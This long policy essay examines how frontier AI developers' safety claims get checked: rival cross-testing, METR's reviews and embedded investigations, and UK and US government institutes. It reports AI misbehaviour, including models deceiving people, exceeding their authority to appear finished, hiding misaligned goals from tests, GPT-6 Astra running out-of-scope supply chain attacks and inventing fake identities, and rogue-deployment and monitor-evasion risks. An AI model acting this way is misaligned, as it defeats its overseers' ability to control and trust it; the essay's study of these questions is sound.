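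After reading through the apparent failures in its jailbreak test, OpenAI's staff concluded that mistakes by its own automatic grader explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The test had put 60 forbidden questions to each model in roughly 20 disguises. The grader marked blunt refusals correctly but often marked tactful ones as failures. In one example, a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against families and disabled people. Opus 4 replied with advice on complying with fair housing law, and the grader marked this as a failure.

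Anthropic had a similar problem with tools. It ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar format in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. The automated auditor also did not reliably stage complicated scenarios about deception and self-preservation, so Anthropic published no figures for those scenarios.

Tests that a company develops on its own models can make a rival's models look worse or better than they are. Anthropic's tool format put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. For one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI used prompts from people attacking particular OpenAI models, so the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

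OpenAI treated the findings on its own models mostly as confirmation of what it already knew and was working on, though it welcomed tests in areas it had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. It wanted more standardised test software and suggested that bodies like UK AISI and CAISI could help. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models and found many ways to improve its evaluations.

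Even so, Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought that releasing the tests openly, so that anyone can run them, would be easier to scale. Coordinated exercises take a lot of organising and often require expertise in models that the testers do not know well. The need for this expertise weakens the argument from expertise, because years of work with Claude did not make Anthropic's staff experts on o3.

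### How far it resembled INWAP

As in INWAP, each side used its own methods. But a Livermore team examines a particular weapon because Los Alamos has to vouch for it, whereas in 2025 neither AI company was challenging its competitor's risk report or any other specific safety prediction. The models were already public, and Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that people had been using them for some time. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had moved on to Opus 4.1, so the findings could not have affected the decision to release the models they described.

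The access was also much shallower than Livermore's, since an API does not expose the internal records a peer would need to assess a claim about sabotage inside the company. Anthropic could not run tests that depended on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could read Claude's and quoted passages from it in its report. OpenAI noticed that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even as it acted deceptively.

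The exercise was more open than INWAP in that anyone can read and dispute both companies' reports, whereas INWAP's findings about warheads are secret.

### Whether anyone has gone further

OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Zaremba thought this kind of collaboration was becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage. The two companies did discuss a follow-up, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported in September 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that article, the companies and their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep any of the other's data.

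Accounts differ on what happened next. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* described negotiations as still under way. Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, which relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting, said that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The Information's word "neared" fits the second account better. Even if the companies had signed, the agreement would have covered the same kind of model as the 2025 exercise.

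A search up to early December 2026 found no case of a developer testing a rival's model before release or reviewing a rival's risk report, though companies could have done either privately. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google and Anthropic for several weeks, but companies can cooperate on safety without examining each other's models. Musk said that xAI's competitors had not accepted his proposal.

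Developers have turned to outside firms instead of rivals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists OpenAI's first embedded assessors, none of which is a rival developer. The companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

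### Trade secrets

One objection is that a thorough test would show a competitor what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. Ehsan adds the danger of distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Any tester who can send a model many questions can also collect outputs for this purpose.

Developers worry about leaks even when the assessor is neutral. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, described fears that evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could carry proprietary information to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. A company that wants those precautions for a neutral evaluator such as METR is unlikely to let staff from a rival such as OpenAI or Google read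 its training records.

Supporters can reply that testers do not need to see everything. The 2025 exercise used an API, and the 2026 draft addressed distillation by banning data retention. Under Musk's proposal, the competitor's tests would go to the model, and nobody would have to disclose its internal workings. These are good answers for tests of a model's behaviour, but they do not help with a risk report, where the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader may be what the company most wants to hide. If the ban on retaining data covered test transcripts, a reviewer who had deleted them also could not prove a disputed finding later.

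### Competition law and liability

Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. If developers regularly test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, the reviews could become a way of sharing commercial plans, even though an agreement to test is not a price-fixing deal. A competitor given a week or two of early access would know from that alone roughly when a launch was coming. The legal risk would grow if the companies agreed to hold back a model, because a regulator might see that as an agreement to limit supply.

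The usual remedy is for the reviewer to report faults and for the developer alone to decide what to do about them, as the director of Los Alamos does with Livermore's findings. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. This reduces the legal risk but doesn't resolve Ehsan's concern that two dominant developers that certify each other could make it harder for smaller ones to enter the market without making anyone much safer.

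Musk argued that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a competitor had warned about it. Companies would find such a warning hard to ignore, but the liability also gives them a reason not to invite one. Ehsan points out that a company that volunteers for testing may end up with a written record of known risks that a company refusing the tests would not have. He concludes that cross-testing probably cannot stay voluntary, because requiring it of every developer would remove this disadvantage.

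### Whether rivals would stay critical and keep access

Two competitors may also share an interest in going easy on each other, because a frightening discovery about one company's model could lead to regulation of both. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents.

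Both companies' 2025 reports seem candid. Anthropic described GPT-4.1 giving details of how to weaponise anthrax, and OpenAI criticised Claude's refusals. Each also praised the other, with Anthropic judging o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models. But no regulation or release depended on the outcome, so they had little to lose by being honest. Involving more companies would make a tacit truce harder to maintain, especially if some were Chinese and had little stake in American regulation, but it would also make the problem of trade secrets much worse. And rivals who criticise each other freely may not stay on good terms, as the Reliable Replacement Warhead contest showed.

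Either company can also end the arrangement by withdrawing access to its models. Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Both companies said the decision was unrelated to the tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers involved, still hoped that cross-testing would become a regular practice.

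Even if the dispute was unrelated, it shows how easily a commercial quarrel could interrupt a safety review. Los Alamos cannot shut Livermore out after an argument, because the law guarantees the reviewers their data. A binding contract could give AI developers some of the same protection, and the 2026 draft was meant to be binding. But a company could still refuse to sign, or refuse to renew when the other side's findings became inconvenient.

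## The case for independent evaluators with deep access

A company that refuses to let a competitor read its training records may still show them to an organisation with no model to sell. METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, all favour some version of this arrangement. They argue that evaluators already know how to test frontier models and examine safety arguments, and that the main thing they lack is evidence held inside the companies. Some of their skill came from the developers. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* An evaluator can also put the same questions to several developers, which a rival could not do without learning their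 secrets.

Access can help even before the evaluator reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR in August when they found a set the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Preparing for review may help weapons designers in the same way, as the National Academies suspected.

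But skilled researchers are also scarce. Business Standard reported that Barnes told Business Insider METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. METR could probably make good use of more access than it has, but it could not quickly give every developer the same scrutiny.

### Criticising a developer's argument

An evaluator can use its access to criticise the developer's safety argument or to build a separate one. METR has done both. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026. In the first three, METR graded the reasoning and the supporting information for each major claim separately, then stated whether it agreed with the claim, so it could accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

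The first review covered the pilot report in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. The argument relied on three general claims about Opus 4:

1. It was unreliable at long, complex tasks.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning when working on complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

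METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the others. Its main objection was about the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic thought a deceptive model would have to work out its strategy in words, where monitors could see it. METR replied that a model might pick up a simple bad habit in training and follow it without writing anything down. The model might recognise a test just as easily without writing anything down, in which case good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence than the company believed.

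This made it important to know how Anthropic had trained the chain of thought, because a developer that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, including several about this training. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider testing the finished model could hardly have found this error, because the evidence was in the training records, which Anthropic's staff searched, not METR.

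Anthropic also addressed many of METR's other points. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, even though METR had added some new ones. METR concluded that the risk was low.

The second review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time, METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR knew of cases of clearly misaligned behaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there were more. It also wanted better evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, because Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its staff.

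Anthropic settled some of METR's objections in private. For example, it had used an automated scan to look for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments, but a basic human check of those had found nothing more worrying. METR then downgraded the problem from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed problems with how it had run SHADE-Arena, the test of hidden sabotage, and said that the model's true performance was probably worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried that the model could sabotage work unnoticed, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Anthropic's report did not contain these corrections, so readers had to rely on METR's account of them.

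### The two versions of the May 2026 review

METR's third review was its most critical. Anthropic had claimed in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It reasoned that the model could not take over the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields.

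The evidence for the first step came mainly from the survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 per cent. The survey therefore could not distinguish a 45 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance, which makes it much too coarse to support a claim that catastrophe is very unlikely.

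The survey's design may also have pushed answers towards low risk. Its opening line told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR mentions no similar follow-up with people whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It also doubted that staff could judge such questions well, because its own controlled trials had found that software developers are poor at estimating the effect of AI on their work.

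METR found gaps in the reasoning too. Anthropic had not explained why AI research would become automated before dangerous work in biology, for example. METR thought this order was probably right but lacked the expertise to investigate it in depth. It also argued that AI could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If models ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

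Anthropic and METR exchanged material for weeks before METR published its review. Anthropic shared its supporting material on 6 March. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions, one on the risk report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both in May and recommended that readers use the first.

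The versions differ on two points, which METR dropped from the update because Anthropic could correct both by editing a sentence. METR classed the first as a significant issue. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but correspondence showed that one of the five people it had followed up with never directly answered the question. The other fifteen participants put the chance that it did below 50 per cent, some of them only after the follow-up. The second issue, which METR classed as minor, was that the survey question was about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the risk report left out that word.

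The updated version still listed four significant issues. Rewording could not fix most of them, so Anthropic would have had to run a better survey or find different evidence. METR suggested an answer option for chances below 1 per cent, a larger sample, neutral wording, and earlier warning signs such as how efficiently the company's algorithms were improving.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in both versions. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original risk report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with the months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Public use had also made METR more confident in its March review. Public use is reasonable evidence about a model already on the market, but a reviewer would not have it when judging a model before release, or one that the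 developer keeps for its own staff.

### The August 2026 risk report

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report under very different conditions. The published table of contents lists eight claims in the section on misalignment. One is that the model is very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report's internal text and described their review as relatively lightweight. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. METR made small changes to its review after hearing from Anthropic, but kept its conclusions.

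Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on their own investigation at Anthropic for the section on automated research. They interviewed staff and examined data on unreleased models. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but METR's earlier doubts about such self-reports also apply to this figure.

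Human researchers still controlled the work. With newer models, METR had found a substantial speed-up without full automation, a milder form of what it had warned about in May. METR could therefore accept that the risk was low and still think the models might have crossed Anthropic's warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. She wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

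Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He did not directly answer the point about the threshold, but promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check.

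This review produced a more serious disagreement than the earlier ones, and access is a likely reason. In May, METR could show that Anthropic's evidence was weak, but in November it could challenge the company's view with its own estimate.

### Whether a reviewer inherits the developer's framing

A reviewer who starts from the developer's text may answer only the developer's questions. In the pilot report, Anthropic divided sabotage into nine pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models. In the report on Opus 4.6, it used eight, omitting the pathway about leaks that harm the developer. In both cases, METR accepted that low risk on every listed pathway meant low risk overall. METR may have had good reasons, but a team that wrote its own list before reading Anthropic's would have been a better check on whether anything was missing.

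METR did sometimes question the framing. In the pilot review, it criticised Anthropic for concentrating on whether a model could sabotage particular experiments and paying too little attention to whether it could steer a safety team towards the wrong ones. In March 2026, it pointed out an unstated assumption behind Anthropic's view that the risk of Claude sabotaging research at other large AI companies was low. That view would be much less certain if one of those companies began using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. The May objection about partial automation challenged the definition of the danger.

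Reviewers can notice what an argument leaves out, at least when they know the subject well, but they still spend most of their time on the claims in front of them. The developer's choice of claims also influences what evidence it collects. If Anthropic surveys staff about full automation, a reviewer can object to the question but has no staff answers to a better one. Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by deciding for themselves what they need to find out.

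### Building a separate argument

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be for the company to stop one.

Each company answered a METR questionnaire about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. Each company also gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. METR ran its own tests, wrote a private report for each company, and asked each one which non-public information METR could disclose. It then wrote a public report about the industry. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it,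 but the agreements gave them no right to approve the final text.

METR modelled its argument on a criminal investigation, asking whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It concluded that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

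METR judged agents' motives mainly from real incidents and from agents' cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to standard tests of what models tend to do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

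The opportunity for harmful behaviour depended on the companies' safeguards. To assess these, METR used the companies' descriptions of their monitoring and the findings of one of its own researchers, who had tested Anthropic's systems from inside the company. The monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. In the same period, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low. The two conclusions are compatible, since a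 small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe, and the internal models METR tested may have been more capable than Opus 4.6. But someone who read only the review of Anthropic's argument would not learn what METR thought agents might already be able to do.

METR says that deep access and broad analysis let it state the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also thinks that regularly assessing a whole company is a more promising way to judge risks from misalignment than assessing one model at its public release.

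METR acknowledged that the project was less independent in other respects. Any participant could leave without public notice until it had approved information for the report. The company with the most embarrassing evidence would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its relationships with the companies, METR rarely contested redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant to the main question.

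METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This weakens one of the main arguments for an evaluator with no model to sell. METR could compare four developers' safeguards, and it may have told each of them privately where it fell short, but customers and legislators could not learn from the public report which company was doing worst. They did get a common standard and a judgement about the industry, which no single developer's risk report could provide.

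### How much assurance an audit gives

Readers learn little from the label "independent assessment" because these projects differed so much in depth. AVERI, founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At level 1, auditors examine a particular system with limited time and access, much as outside testers already do. At higher levels, they see more of the company's non-public information and rely less on its word. Level 4 involves continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and AVERI considers it strong enough to support an international treaty.

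On that scale, METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section would rank near the bottom, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's text. The Frontier Risk Report and the 11-week investigation would rank higher, since METR used internal models or data and reached its own conclusions. Neither comes close to level 4. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR relied on the companies' own statements for some important facts, including whether they had trained their models' reasoning to look readable.

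The pilot review shows how hard it is to verify what a company says. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, who gave no substantially different account. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from its earlier models to Opus 4. The embedding agreements of October and November 2026 may make such checks easier, but access is still at the companies' discretion, as Mother Jones noted. An auditor that has to preserve a company's goodwill can catch honest mistakes, like the one about the chain of thought, more easily than deliberate deception.

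## The case for government institutes

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. A government could pass a law giving its testers a right of access. Governments also have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators mostly lack. Supporters of government institutes think these advantages, together with public money and a duty to the public, make the state the natural choice to check the most serious safety predictions.

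When the British government founded what is now UK AISI in 2023, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments could run evaluations on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, testers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon need to know which steps usually defeat people who try. Publishing those steps would be dangerous, so a private evaluator has to find an expert who already knows them or test without that knowledge. Governments have much less of an advantage in checking claims about sabotage inside a developer, because they have no comparable store of secret knowledge about misaligned AI.

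### Money, staff and agreements

On its website, AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

By late November 2026, the US centre, CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that it receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. At an assumed $250,000 per employee, its entire budget would pay for 40 staff and leave nothing for computing.

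UK AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests may understate a model's cyber risk, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It wanted readers of such risk estimates to consider how much computing went into them.

Both institutes get models through voluntary agreements. The US centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the centre's work in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as unclassified evaluations, mainly of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre also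 assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and can work with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies.

Even a small institute can find security flaws that a developer has missed. In July 2025 a CAISI team attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two new flaws the team found, which could have let a skilled attacker control the computers available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the whole attack worked about half the time. Early access had helped CAISI understand how the product was built, but the team attacked the version OpenAI had already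 released.

### What UK AISI found in 2026

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range representing a small, weakly defended network. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so UK AISI could draw on expertise that few private evaluators have.

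The hardest of these ranges, Zero Energy, simulated a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it and chose not to plant a route in. A model started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

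A typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so computing was probably a small expense compared with five months of skilled work on the network. The computing budget matters more for interpreting GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, because that model might have done better with a larger budget or better tools.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several limits of the test. A router misconfiguration gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended. The models' own safeguards and one of Windows' main password protections were off, and no security team was watching the network. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, while UK AISI thought the models could probably do more than it had seen.

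The failed forecast shows that well-funded specialists with help from a national cyber agency can still badly underestimate the next generation of models. UK AISI found its mistake by running the test, and it published the result. But it had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the findings came out only about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the released version had stricter safeguards.

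Zero Energy measured capability, whereas UK AISI had earlier studied GPT-6 Astra's propensities. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, and with OpenAI's cyber filters off, UK AISI ran a simulated security exercise to test whether the model would attack software outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people use, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported. GPT-6 Astra also invented fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

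GPT-6 Astra often requested permission first. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Some of the attacks therefore look more like misreadings of vague instructions than defiance. However, the model still occasionally completed an attack after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems. UK AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

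UK AISI chose the questions in both tests, and published accounts do not compare the results with anything OpenAI had predicted. The results are useful evidence about the models, but a review of OpenAI's safety predictions would show more about whether those predictions were accurate.

### Who can demand a model or delay its release

In November 2026 a House of Commons committee pointed out that UK AISI depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee wanted a separate regulator with legal powers to require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence. Keeping the roles separate may help developers talk more freely to testers, who could not punish them.

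British ministers had planned a narrower law requiring companies to submit models to UK AISI, but they postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticized the AI security plans the government announced in October 2026 for placing no obligation on developers.

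CAISI has no power to hold back a model either. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme led by other agencies. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, regarded the scheme as licensing in practice. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered.

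The US government has also stopped a release by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because officials were worried about a possible way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of such powers in this way. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department withdrew the controls after a national security review with the company, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government could act quickly, but without published evidence nobody else could judge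 whether it was right.

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, through its AI Office, to enforce the European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can fine developers that do not comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

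It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers yet. The Act allows it to start with an informal dialogue, which might leave no public record. A developer also does not have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The rules mainly concern models on the European market, so the Commission has less power over a model that only a developer's own staff in California use, and much of the sabotage risk comes from this kind of internal use.

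### Access that another government can stop

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying only certain US organisations had it, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. UK AISI still had early access to some other models and had already tested GPT-6 Astra.

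By mid-October UK AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident this would continue but accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume any outcome was permanent.

Supporters of government institutes can answer that voluntary access has already produced valuable findings, and that a law would make access more secure. This answer is stronger in the United States than in Britain. If the US government barred a company from sharing a model that British law required it to submit, Britain could keep the model off its market but could not make the company hand it over. The EU might have the same difficulty, although its larger market would give a developer more reason to seek a compromise.

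### Political direction and national interest

Ministers can also change what an institute looks for. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He insisted that its work would not change (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow, so the government was seeking economic help from a company whose models its institute tests.

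The US centre has a more obvious conflict of interest. NIST asks it both to test American technology for danger and to guard that technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A harsh finding about an American model could give those governments a reason to regulate it. Britain has no major AI developer of its own to protect, which should make it easier for UK AISI to publish harsh findings.

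A government might also be too harsh and use safety reviews to punish a company. The US order gives officials a role in choosing a model's first users, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that they could use that role against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that Anthropic was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

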